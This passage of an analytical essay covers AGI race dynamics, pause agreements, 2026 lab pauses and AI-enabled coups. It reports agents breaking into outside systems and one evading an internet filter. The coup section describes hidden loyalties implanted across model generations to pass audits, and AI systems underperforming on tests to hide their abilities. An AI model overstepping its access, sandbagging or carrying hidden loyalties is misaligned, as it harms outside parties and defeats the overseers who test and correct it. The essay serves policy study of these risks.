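If N is 1, the condition becomes V = r, as it does under the common rule, so in this model a complete merger would be as safe as a perfect common rule. But merging three American labs would leave China as a rival. If we count China as a fourth lab, the merger takes N from four to two and lowers the probability of catastrophe from 81 to 53 percent, compared with 6 percent for a complete merger.

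The 6 percent figure also depends on the labs almost stopping capability research for years. A shared rule that delayed them by at most a year would be only slightly safer than a race between two labs. That difference is too small for a government to use in choosing between a weak rule and a partial merger.

The most important assumption is that time makes AI safer. In Gan's calibration, another year of safety research reduces the hazard at every later stage to 36 percent of what it would have been, and half of the learning needs no dedicated computing power. If researchers learned nothing in that time, V would be negative, and labs would have no reason to slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule. Someone who thinks little useful safety research is possible until dangerous systems exist should therefore expect much less from any policy that slows development.

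In this model, a large κ means that a small lead is decisive. Gan uses a modest value, at which a lab one year ahead of two evenly matched rivals wins the prize 55 percent of the time. With three labs, halving κ lowers the chance of catastrophe to 49 percent, slightly below what it would be if one lab were removed instead. If κ is doubled, the labs put everything except their safety budget into research, and the chance of catastrophe is 81 percent. A race is more dangerous when labs believe that a few months' lead will be decisive, even if they are wrong.

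### When each lab adds its own hazard

In his main calculation, Gan divides a fixed total hazard among the labs, so a fourth lab adds danger only by making all of them move faster. This separates the effect of competition from the effect of having more labs that could each cause a disaster. He also tries the more realistic assumption that each lab adds its own hazard.

More competition therefore doesn't always make each lab race harder. With Gan's values, the V at which labs stop speeding up is 7.5 percent for two labs, 8.3 percent for three, 8.0 percent for four and 7.5 percent for five. It falls after three labs because a fixed prize is a smaller part of what a larger industry has at stake. Each of five labs would be as careful as each of two, but the total hazard would be two and a half times as large. Gan finds that overall risk still rises with each lab added, from one to five, as we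 would expect from the repeated-draws argument.

### When only one lab slows down

A lab can also slow down alone. If one of three does as little research as the common rule would require, the other two slow only from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent. That is 27 percent of the reduction the common rule would achieve if all three followed it. Milder restraint by one lab achieves about the same share. If one lab limits itself to 10 percent, the risk falls to 68 percent, compared with 52 percent if all three do the same.

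Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic about leading by example. In their model, rivals respond to a credible promise of caution by slowing down too, which can leave every firm better off. In Gan's model, rivals may either slow down or speed up. When one lab slows down, each of the others is more likely to win, so it has more to lose in a catastrophe. But with several labs still in the race, it may also gain more from each extra month of speed. Gan finds that rivals respond to a small act of restraint by slowing down only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times what each lab keeps regardless, where N is the number of labs. This is always true with two labs. In his calibration, three labs are exactly on the boundary, and with four the others would speed up.

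A company's promise of caution is therefore most likely to spread to its rivals when there are few of them. The company would still have to convince them that it will keep its promise, because in Gan's model a lab that has agreed to go slowly always gains by secretly speeding up.

### If every lab published everything

Gan's most surprising result is that labs would slow to the pace of the common rule, without anyone setting a speed limit, if each immediately published all its capability findings. Publishing would remove both reasons for racing. Labs would all work from the same knowledge, so none could get ahead and research wouldn't improve a lab's chance of winning the prize. Each lab's research would also bring everybody's arrival date closer and raise everybody's hazard in the same proportion, so a lab would weigh the whole hazard against its own gain from arriving earlier.

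The result depends on complete and immediate publication. If labs publish with a delay of a few months, each has a head start for those months. If they keep some research private, they can still race on that research. If they publish openly, foreign rivals will read the findings too. Gan leaves this out of his model.

The catastrophe in his model is also a loss of control, and he doesn't include the danger that someone else uses the findings to attack. If attack is much easier than defense, publication could prevent a race between labs and still give thousands of people the means to make a weapon. Publication is therefore a poor policy for research that would help someone design a virus, even if it would work well for most other research.

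Today's open-weight models don't meet the conditions, because a developer can publish a finished model and still keep its methods for the next one secret. Monitoring a lab's safety spending doesn't meet them either, because it doesn't give rivals any capability findings.

### How rivals might make each other safer

*The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports that industry insiders think the race may be incompatible with safety. The models above mostly support this view, but they leave out several ways a rival might help.

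Rival firms may delay a release to learn from each other's mistakes. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can release an AI product now or test it and release it later. Releasing first wins a larger share of the market, so both may release too early. But if the firms use similar technology and their own tests are unreliable, each would like the other to go first and reveal whether the product is safe. One or both may then wait longer than is best for their joint profits.

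Choi and colleagues assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product without further harm. That is reasonable for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but not for a system that escapes. Similar technology can also make the race worse. If rival products share the same risks, both are more likely to turn out safe, and the reward for releasing first is larger when they do. The model is therefore a reason to expect some caution about ordinary products, but only a weak reason to expect it about the most dangerous systems.

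Rivals can also scrutinise each other. A competitor's researchers have the skill to find flaws in a released model and a commercial reason to publicise them. But they can't test a model that its developer uses only internally, and the most dangerous systems may stay internal for months. In Gan's calibration, three quarters of the hazard comes in the last three of the 18 months, when a developer would have the strongest reason to keep its best systems for its own research.

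In September, Amodei proposed independent evaluators who would work inside the labs with the same kind of access as employees, so they could examine these systems. They could do the same in a single merged project. If such evaluators are available, the need for scrutiny is a weaker argument for keeping several companies.

Customers might also prefer safer systems. In Gan's model, labs get no benefit from this, and a month's head start improves a lab's odds against each rival by about 8 percent. If a reputation for caution improved those odds by as much for each month of delay, speed would no longer help a lab win, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 12 percent. A company whose agents delete its clients' files will lose business, but for an effect this large, customers would have to care a great deal about the risks that could lead to catastrophe. They also cannot see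 the systems that a developer uses only internally.

The response to Amodei's essay is the clearest recent example of competition helping safety. According to The New Indian Express, the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it within 48 hours. Anthropic had committed to accepting embedded evaluators whatever its rivals did, and the news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match that commitment. A company that doesn't want to look less responsible than its competitor may copy a safeguard much faster than a government could require it.

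This is some evidence for Hadshar and Davidson's view that rivals can push each other toward safety, but it only covers promises, and the promised safeguard needn't slow anyone down. Promising to train the next model six months later would be a much bigger sacrifice. Companies may well copy easy safeguards and refuse burdensome ones.

Better safeguards could also encourage labs to go faster. Gan considers what would happen if safety research became 25 percent more productive at every lab. If the labs kept the same speed, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But they would raise the share of computing power they devote to research from 50 to 61 percent, so the risk would fall only to 66 percent. Over a range of larger improvements, this speedup cancels 26 to 34 percent of the benefit. Copying safeguards is still well worth doing, but it helps less because labs speed up in response.

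### Adding a more careful project

Someone who distrusts the existing labs might start a more careful one. Its supporters hope that it will win, or that the others will imitate it.

Armstrong and colleagues' model can be extended to include a team that always takes full precautions. When two ordinary teams race without knowing anyone's capability, and μ and e are both 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent. A third ordinary team raises it to 67 percent. If the third team is the careful one instead, the chance stays at almost exactly 50 percent. The careful team wins less than 4 percent of the time, because the other two nearly always finish first, and they become very slightly less careful in response to it.

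The result is different if the careful team is also far more capable. If its capability is between 1 and 2 while the others' is between 0 and 1, it wins about 60 percent of the time. The others cut their precautions from 0.5 to about 0.27 to keep up, but the overall chance of disaster still falls to 29 percent. A careful entrant therefore needs enough talent and computing power to make up for the speed it loses by taking precautions. This is hard for most new projects because they start behind.

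Staying careful may be harder still for a new project. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and presented their company as a safer alternative. Kim reports in *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way* that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at both companies, wrote in September that neither was acting responsibly and that they were "gambling with our lives". He is only one former employee, and we can't observe what OpenAI would have done without Anthropic. But his account fits the models, in which a lab's speed depends on its rivals as well as its intentions. The founders of a new project should ask what would stop it from making the same choices once it is behind and needs money.

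This might be easier for a public project, because it doesn't need to win the market to survive. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public entrant can improve welfare in some circumstances. The Harris School of Public Policy says such a project could offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private firms to be more careful. It also says Switzerland is working on something similar. Like the responsible project Davidson imagined, a public project could help without finishing first, if private labs used its safety methods. But a great power's public project might be as competitive as any company if its government came to see it as the way to beat a rival state.

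### What the models leave out

In all three models of the race to AGI, the firms agree about the danger. Real developers disagree, so the unilateralist's curse can affect how fast labs work as well as whether they release a system. The most optimistic lab may race even if all the others would rather stop, and its speed may lead them to race too.

Gan's common rule maximizes the labs' joint payoff, so it ignores the harm a catastrophe would do to other people and the benefit to customers of getting better AI sooner. An agreement among competitors to go slowly could also become an agreement to keep prices high. Gan thinks regulators could distinguish limits on research from limits on output or prices, but he doesn't show that an exemption from antitrust law would be harmless.

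The models simplify timing. Gan's labs each choose one level of research and keep to it for the whole period. Real labs could change speed when a rival fell behind or a test went badly, as the two firms do in another recent model, by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh. Gan's labs are also level with one another in a symmetric race, so none builds a lead and then has to decide whether to use it to work on safety.

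## Whether a lead is used to slow down

Aschenbrenner argues that getting ahead can improve safety because a developer with a long lead has time to stop and check its systems. At the rate of learning in Gan's model, seven weeks of safety research, about as long as a leading model typically stays ahead, would cut the later hazard by about 13 percent. Six months would cut it by 40 percent, and two years by 87 percent. But a leader that uses its whole lead for safety research ends up level with its rival, and it may prefer to use that time to pull further ahead.

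### When both sides would rather wait

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a post by a philosophy teacher, uses a game to work out when an agreement to pause could hold. Two developers each choose whether to build AGI or pause. If neither builds, both get zero. Otherwise, the winner's system causes a catastrophe with probability p. W is the value of winning with an aligned system, L is the loss from being dominated by a rival's aligned system, and D is the loss in a catastrophe.

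If the rival pauses, a developer's expected payoff is (1 − p)W − pD from building and zero from pausing too. Pausing is therefore better if p is greater than W/(W + D). That threshold is 50 percent if a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, 10 percent if it is nine times as bad, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad.

If the rival builds, pausing no longer prevents a catastrophe. A developer that pauses has an expected payoff of −(1 − p)L − pD. One that races wins half the time, for an expected payoff of (1 − p)(W − L)/2 − pD. Racing is better by (1 − p)(W + L)/2, however large D is. Both sides racing is therefore always an equilibrium, meaning that neither gains by changing its choice alone. Above the threshold, both sides pausing is an equilibrium too.

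With W and L at 100, D at 900 and p at 20 percent, a developer's expected payoffs are:

| | Rival pauses | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Developer pauses | 0 | −260 |
| Developer builds | −100 | −180 |

Below the threshold, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which building is the better choice whatever the rival does. Above it, the game is a stag hunt, in which both sides do best if neither builds, but each will build if it expects the other to. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, similarly describe a race between states to build superintelligence as a trust dilemma. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model two countries that choose between normal and accelerated development. They find that cooperation becomes more stable once the perceived downsides of AGI exceed the advantage of being first, although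 both countries may still accelerate.

In the example, pausing is the better bet if the developer thinks the rival is at least 44 percent likely to pause. If p is only 11 percent, just above the threshold, the developer has to be 90 percent sure that the rival will pause. L doesn't affect that threshold, but it does affect how much trust a pause requires. If being dominated is as bad as a catastrophe, so that L is also 900, the required likelihood rises from 44 to 80 percent. People who dread a Chinese victory could therefore still agree to a pause, but they would need much better ways to verify it.

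The post is a reply to Hunter Ash, who argues that restraint can't work unless the chance of catastrophe is well above 50 percent. A country can build nuclear weapons and hold them in reserve, but Ash thinks that building AGI and using it are the same act, so the loser never gets to retaliate. His figure is about right if a catastrophe is only as bad as winning is good, but most people would say it is far worse. However, one reader of the post pointed out that a leader might expect superintelligence to let them live almost forever instead of dying of old age, which would make winning worth a great deal to them. The disagreement is therefore partly about what the people in charge want.

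The game also assumes that only the winner's system matters. But a misaligned system built by the loser might still cause a catastrophe, with probability k, when the winner's system is aligned. If W and L are equal, joining a race then spares a developer an expected loss of (1 − p)W from being dominated, but adds (1 − p)pk to the chance of catastrophe. Joining is worthwhile only if p is less than W/(kD). With D at nine times W and k at 1, that limit is 11 percent. Above that limit, a developer does better by pausing even if its rival is certain to build. In the example, joining the race would now give −324, compared with −260 for staying out. If k is a quarter, the limit rises to 44 percent.

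The two conditions that people conflate therefore have opposite effects on a developer's decision to build. If a small lead is decisive, the first system determines the outcome, so a developer that expects its rival to build has a reason to build too. If attack beats defense, a second system is another danger to its own developer, which is a reason not to build it. This deters only developers who believe their own system might be misaligned.

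### When the rival is expected to go ahead

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) is much more pessimistic. It models the end of a race, when two players could each deploy AGI and the first to do so takes most of its value. Let V be the value of AGI, S the follower's share of it, I the cost of deploying, p the probability of a catastrophe, and D the damage it would do to each player. The leader expects (1 − S)(1 − p)V − pD − I, and the follower expects S(1 − p)V − pD. Both suffer equally in a catastrophe, so pD cancels when a player compares leading with following. The player therefore deploys as soon as V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)(1 − p)), no matter how large D is.

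Deploying is worthwhile in itself only if V exceeds (I + pD)/((1 − S)(1 − p)). Tan calls the range between these two values the suicide region, where each player deploys first although it expects to lose by doing so. Suppose that I is 10, p is 20 percent, D is 900 and the follower gets nothing. A player will deploy an AGI worth 12.5, although it would need to be worth 237.5 to justify the risk. If D is ten times larger, the second figure rises to 2,262.5 and the first stays the same, so a worse catastrophe widens the suicide region. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a state that doesn't strike can expect to survive, so a more destructive war is a stronger deterrent.

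D cancels out in Tan's analysis just as it does in the build-or-pause game, where the cancellation makes racing an equilibrium. The two analyses differ over what happens if a developer holds back. Tan thinks the race is already under way, so the rival will go ahead and the only choice is between leading and following. If the rival would also wait, deploying should be compared with a world in which nobody deploys, and D no longer cancels.

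A lead changes the comparison too, because Tan's model assumes that the developers are evenly matched. A developer that knows it is six months ahead has no reason to fear that its rival will deploy next week. Tan also assumes that the chance of alignment rises with time spent on research, so the leader could use most of those months to raise that chance. His model therefore describes a close race better than a lopsided one, and it gives some support to the case for a lead.

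But a leader may not wait if it believes it is safer than its rival. Suppose a developer thinks it has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and its rival has a 30 percent chance. With D at 900, going first is worth an extra 90 because it keeps the rival from deploying. Tan calls this the saviour premium. In the example, it exceeds the cost of deployment, so the developer would rather lead than follow even if AGI were worth nothing. The more the developer fears catastrophe, the larger the premium. If each developer believes it is the more careful one, both will hurry to deploy first.

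Tan proposes two remedies: making developers liable for the harm they cause, and sharing the prize. In the example, the suicide region disappears only once the follower receives about 49 percent of the value, so a promise to give away a small part of the profits would do almost nothing.

### A leader that lets its rival catch up

In these games each developer makes a single choice. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time, so one can build a lead and then decide what to do with it. Each firm picks a speed between zero (a pause) and full speed. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research and institutions, rises at a constant fraction g of full speed. Disaster is possible only while the more capable firm is above the threshold. The risk may grow with the firm's distance above it, and a disaster permanently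 ends both firms' profits.

Two firms might follow either a racing pattern or a pacing pattern. In the racing pattern, both always go at full speed. In the pacing pattern, the follower goes at full speed until it catches up. The leader may race for a while, but then it pauses, or moves only as fast as the safety threshold, until the firms are level. If they are not too far above the threshold, both then wait for safety to catch up and advance along with it. The leader in this pattern slows down, as proponents of the safety argument hope, but loses its lead by doing so.

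Whether firms behave this way depends on the hazard. Suppose that full-speed development raises a firm's own profits at a rate of 20 percent a year and cuts its rival's at 10 percent a year, and that the threshold moves at half speed. The profits of two racing firms then grow by 10 percent a year and those of two pacing firms by 5 percent. If the hazard is a constant rate below 5 percent a year, racing is worth the risk to both. Slowing down alone is more expensive. A firm that drops to half speed beside a racing rival gives up 10 points of growth, so it will do this only if the hazard is above 10 percent. Writing α for the 20 percent and β for the 10 percent gives three regions:

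| Hazard above the threshold | In the example | Patterns that are equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 5% a year | Racing |
| Between the two limits | 5% to 10% a year | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 10% a year | Pacing |

In the middle region, the leader's choice depends on what it expects the rival to do after catching up. Slowing down leads to lasting safety if the rival will then slow down too, but if the rival will never stop racing, the leader gives up its advantage for only a short safe period. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader facing a rival that never stops does 1.5 percent worse by slowing down than by racing at once, a gap small enough that a modest penalty for racing could reverse the choice.

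When safety research is faster, a firm gives up less growth by keeping pace with it. If the threshold moves at 90 percent of full speed instead of half, the firm gives up very little growth, so the two limits fall to 1 and 2 percent a year.

A pause doesn't make existing systems less capable, so the hazard continues until safety catches up. If safety is far behind, the leader in this model never pauses, because it would give up years of growth and still be exposed to disaster while it waited. A developer that plans to pull far ahead first and be careful later may therefore no longer want to slow down once it has the lead.

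Secrecy also makes restraint harder. Suppose each firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival deploys a model, after a fixed lag. A firm can then race in private while its rival keeps to the agreed pace, and gain a lasting lead before the rival notices. In the example above, with a hazard of 6 percent a year and profits discounted at 30 percent a year, pacing is stable only if the lag is shorter than about ten and a half months. At a hazard of 9 percent, the lag can be as long as six years. If the hazard is below the lower limit, no amount of openness makes pacing stable, and if it is above the upper limit, pacing can be stable with any lag. If growth, hazard and discounting were all ten times faster, as they might be during an intelligence explosion, the maximum lag of ten and a half months would fall to about one month.

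Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance through evaluators who work inside them. Amodei's proposal for such evaluators doesn't require anyone to slow down, but in this model it could make slowing down possible. For that to work, the evaluators would have to tell rivals enough to expose a firm that was racing. Reporting only to the firm's own board wouldn't shorten the lag.

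Two of the model's assumptions are optimistic. The threshold rises at the same rate whatever the firms do, so neither has to divert chips or staff to safety. Both firms also know exactly where the threshold is, whereas a real leader that wrongly thinks it is below the threshold will go at full speed even under the pacing pattern. A third assumption, that the firms care only about their own profits, is pessimistic. If they also cared about the harm to everyone else, they would be more willing to pace.

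### Close races and lopsided ones

So far the follower has only tried to catch up. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, ask when states would deploy a dangerous technology before learning how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or if the follower is not very capable, it doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. A lead then protects everyone, since the leader has time to make the technology safe and the follower holds back. But a capable follower that regards the leader as a bitter enemy might take the risk while still behind.

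A long lead therefore seems safer between two American companies than between hostile great powers. It would also help if the leader convinced the laggard that losing is tolerable, for example by promising it a share of the benefits and leaving its government alone.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly changes the chance of winning. States that learn they are far apart in capabilities compete less, while states that learn they are close cut safety drastically. Even so, the paper finds that the risk is usually lower when capabilities are public than when each state knows only its own. In Armstrong and colleagues' example of two evenly matched teams, the risk was higher when capabilities were public, so openness doesn't always make a race safer. It seems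 most useful when rivals already have an agreement that they want to check.

### How people behave in an experimental race

There is little direct evidence about whether people who are ahead take more care. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) paired people online and asked them to act as companies competing for technological supremacy. In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2.

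Unsafe choices could ruin only the winner. A winner who had always chosen the unsafe option lost everything with a probability of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the treatment, and the risk was proportionally lower for those who had chosen it less often. The main analysis covers 338 participants:

| Maximum risk | Participants | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% |
| 60% | 105 | 56% |
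| 90% | 136 | 56% |

The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60, but found practically no difference (an effect size of 0.03 standard deviations). Participants in the 10 percent treatment, which the researchers added later, chose the unsafe option somewhat more often than the other two groups, by about a third of a standard deviation. Participants' general attitude to risk, which the researchers measured with a choice of gambles, didn't predict how they played.

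High stakes for each player did surprisingly little to prevent unsafe choices. In a nine-round game with a 90 percent maximum risk, two players who always chose the safe option would each expect 59 points, while two who always chose the unsafe option would each expect about 7. Participants still chose the unsafe option more than half the time.

The opponent's behavior mattered more. A participant's odds of choosing the unsafe option were roughly twice as high if the opponent had just chosen it. This fits the stag hunt, in which each side's caution depends on what it expects the other to do.

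The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen safely, each step ahead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. The researchers hadn't planned to test for this, and the result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just made an unsafe choice while their opponent played safe, those further ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to do it again. Being ahead may therefore help cautious players stay cautious, but the experiment gives little reason to think it makes reckless players careful.

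The experiment also differs from an AGI race in that its losers were safe from the winner's mistakes, whereas a misaligned AGI could harm everyone. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge this and note that real races are longer and have more competitors.

### What the companies did in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it will apply to more capable models, and dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

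The reasoning is understandable, since a careful company that pauses in a close race may lose first place to a careless one. But the leading American companies are only weeks apart, so the condition is rarely met. If every developer in a close race adopted the same rule, none would pause. In the build-or-pause game, this is the equilibrium in which both sides race because each expects the other to.

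OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work that summer, with rivals close behind. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused for two weeks part of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) says it also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had broken into outside organizations during tests, reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

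OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in training got around a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to the Press Trust of India, the company said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models that involved tools. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within the limits it had been given in internal tests.

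These pauses are some evidence against Tan, who predicts that disasters short of extinction won't slow the race because the prize for winning remains. They also show that a company doesn't need a long lead to stop for a few weeks. But each pause followed a specific failure, and the summer ones covered only part of the companies' work. A company has selfish reasons to stop a training run whose agents are breaking into other people's computers. The safety argument would have much stronger support if a leader stopped because it didn't yet understand its next system well enough, even though nothing was visibly wrong.

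The pauses haven't produced a lasting drop in the number of new models, judging by Amar Ujala's count of releases in October and November. This is only indirect evidence about the speed of development, since companies may have trained some of those models before the pauses.

Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) treats slowing down as something the industry has to do together. It proposes embedded evaluators, coordination among companies on the pace of progress, and then cooperation between countries. Anthropic has committed unilaterally only to the evaluators. Fudenberg and Koh note that in July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had already signed a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. The signatories seem to think their companies are in the middle region of the model, where each would accept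 a slower pace if it could count on the others to do the same.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September, provides little of that assurance. The Associated Press and Forbes describe a voluntary agreement on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. None of these limits how fast a company may train its next model, and the government can't enforce the accord in court. An auditor could help companies trust one another, but only if its findings reached their competitors.

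Trump also vowed that day never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press. This matters for the case for merging American projects, because the government supervising a merged project would largely decide whether to use its longer lead for safety.

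## Power grabs under one project and under several

A long lead gives the people in charge of an AGI project time to work on safety, but also time to take over their own country. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) calls such a takeover a "snap coup". Whoever controls a superintelligence could subvert the government and the army, so a state might beat its foreign rivals to AGI and then fall to one of its own officials or executives.

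### How a few people could seize a state

Coups have always needed a lot of people. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from the fact that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but coups are rare in mature democracies, where soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be too.

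AI could weaken this protection by replacing the people who might refuse. An army that fears falling behind its enemies may buy robots and drones that fight without soldiers, and a government may automate its offices to save money. A plotter wouldn't have to wait until AI had replaced everyone, because a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup, provided they could keep the rest of the army from intervening.

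The machines also have to obey the plotter, and their obedience might not even be secret. A president who is commander-in-chief has a respectable reason for wanting military robots to follow presidential orders. Davidson and colleagues imagine an army that rushes to buy such robots during a crisis and trains them to obey both the law and the head of state, without deciding which comes first. A better rule is hard to write because courts and presidents sometimes disagree about what the law is, and generals may not want a weapon that decides whether an order is legal.

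Someone could also give a major AI system a hidden loyalty. At present this would take a lot of skilled work, and colleagues would probably notice. But once AI systems do most of a company's research, its chief executive could tell them to make the next generation secretly loyal to the chief executive. That generation would pass the loyalty on to its successors, and eventually to the systems that design or control weapons. An army could test its robots carefully and find no sign of this loyalty, because the systems that built them would have worked hard to make them pass.

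Auditors can find some hidden goals in current models if they have enough access. In an experiment by Marks and colleagues (2025), which Davidson and colleagues cite, the teams that could examine a model's training data found its hidden objective, but a team that could only question the model did not. A real plotter would be harder to catch, since they would be trying to hide the model's loyalty and might have better AI than the auditors.

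Someone with much better AI than everyone else might be able to seize power without robots that are already in service. Employees of AI companies can often use a model months before the public. As models become more dangerous, companies will have good reasons to restrict them even internally, but a chief executive or a president may be able to demand an exemption. If AI systems also replace the researchers, few other people will need access. One person could then direct millions of AI systems with expert-level skills and have them do badly on tests so that outsiders underestimate their abilities.

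Power could also shift to a company without anyone planning it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper about the AI that companies use internally, describes how governments might come to depend on such systems for critical operations. That dependence could give a company leverage over the state.

Davidson and colleagues wrote that all this would take capabilities far beyond those of 2025. AI hacking capabilities have advanced fastest since then. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos* argues that Claude Mythos, a 2026 model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for public release, reduces the number of people needed to cause targeted disruption. That makes some coups easier, but a coup takes more than disruption. For example, cutting off a ministry's communications for a day helps a plotter who already has troops, but it doesn't provide the troops.

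### What a rival project could do about it

Davidson and colleagues describe several routes to power. A rival project with similar systems would be useful against most of them, and a merger would remove it:

| Route to power | What the plotter needs first | What a rival project could do |
|---|---|---|
| The army's robots openly obey one leader | Many autonomous weapons in service | Little, since the leader commands every supplier's robots |
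| The robots have a hidden loyalty | Many autonomous weapons in service | Inspect them, and supply some of them |
| The plotter hacks the robots | Many autonomous weapons in service | Find the flaws first and help the army fix them |
| The plotter secretly builds an army | Automated factories and far better weapons research | Notice the build-up and design defenses |
| An elected leader removes the checks on executive power | Far better political and legal advice than opponents have | Give the opponents equally good advice |

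Suppose two rival projects inspect the army's robots, and each has an independent 60 percent chance of finding a hidden loyalty. The chance that both miss it is 16 percent. With only one project, the army has to rely on auditors with weaker AI or on the project itself, whose AI systems may share the loyalty.

However, rivals can inspect only what they are allowed to see. A company won't show its training data to a competitor unless a law or contract requires it, and the experiment by Marks and colleagues suggests that questioning a finished model may not be enough. Having rivals is therefore a weaker protection than it seems unless independent inspectors also have a right of access.

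An army that buys robots from several manufacturers can still depend on a single AI project. If three manufacturers all used the same project's AI to design their robots, that project could give all their robots the same hidden loyalty. Davidson and colleagues therefore want armies to use AI from several projects as well as robots from several manufacturers. If a country's AGI projects merged into one, its army could no longer get AI from several domestic projects.

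Competition also gives companies a reason to sell their best systems. A monopolist could sell a weaker model at a high price and keep the best one for itself. Five companies with equally good models could all try the same, but any one of them could make a fortune by selling its best model. The opposition, the courts and the press are therefore more likely to have good AI of their own if there are several projects.

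A single project would probably also be closer to the president. Forethought's note on merging Western projects points out that the president's attention is limited, so the government can work more closely with one project than with five. A president who wanted help with a coup would have to win over one director, perhaps a political appointee, instead of five chief executives who answer to different boards.

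Rival AGI projects, however many there are, would not protect a country whose leader openly commands all its robots. Protecting it requires a different chain of command. Davidson and colleagues suggest that each officer could control a small group of robots, so that a general would still have to go through many people, or that several officials could have to approve any order to a large group. The robots could also have a simple off switch that doesn't depend on the AI controlling them.

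### More projects, more people who might try

One objection to having several projects is that each adds a chief executive who might attempt a coup. Suppose the president and the head of each project each have a 2 percent chance of attempting one. One project means two potential plotters and about a 4 percent chance of an attempt, while five projects mean six potential plotters and about an 11 percent chance. If half of all attempts succeed when there is one project, five projects are safer only if their rivalry cuts the success rate below about one in six.

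This may be easier than it sounds, because the 2 percent would probably fall if there were more projects. Davidson and colleagues think many leaders would consider a coup only if they saw a clear opportunity. If so, rivals who make a coup less likely to succeed would also make attempts less common. If each leader's chance of attempting one fell to 1 percent, five projects would be safer than one as long as fewer than a third of attempts succeeded.

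If attack is easier than defense, one project's attempt to seize power might succeed even against several strong opponents. With five equal projects, four can contain the fifth only if defense takes no more than four times the resources of attack. A plotter who wants to rule a country can use an advantage in hacking, which could turn the army's own robots against it. A lethal virus is much less useful because it leaves the plotter with fewer people to rule and no government. The plotter could threaten to release it, but other projects might be able to make the same threat.

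Rivals may also be too far behind to help, since a lead of a few months becomes a much larger gap in capability once AI speeds up research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that a lead in wealth also widens if growth keeps accelerating, even when everyone follows the same growth path. A rival's auditors might no longer understand the leader's systems, and its defenses could be obsolete before they were built.

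If a small lead is decisive, having several projects does little to prevent coups. But it doesn't add much danger either, because only the leading project and the government above it could seize power. A merger would leave roughly the same number of potential plotters and lengthen their lead over everyone else. In that situation, the rules that bind the leading project matter much more than the number of projects behind it.

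### Whether a coup would be better than an AI takeover

A merger that made a misaligned system less likely might be worth some extra risk of a coup. *AI-enabled coups*, the online post that introduced the report, argues that so few people work on coups that the problem deserves more work even if a human takeover would be only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover. One reader replied that, on that assumption, a coup could be good. If the chance of an AI takeover is 20 percent and a coup would prevent it, the coup replaces a 20 percent chance of losing everything with a sure loss one tenth as large.

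Another participant answered that a coup attempt would give misaligned systems an excellent opportunity to take over. The plotter would have to trust AI systems to seize power without human supervision, since most people would oppose the plot. If the systems then handed over power as instructed, alignment was probably going well and an AI takeover was unlikely anyway, so the coup would mostly have replaced futures in which nobody took over.

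This answer seems right, at least during a close international race, because a dictator in one country would still be racing foreign rivals. A misaligned system might also keep the dictator as a figurehead for as long as that was useful. Many precautions reduce both risks. For example, auditing a system for loyalty to a chief executive may also reveal goals that nobody intended.

### The argument for a monopoly

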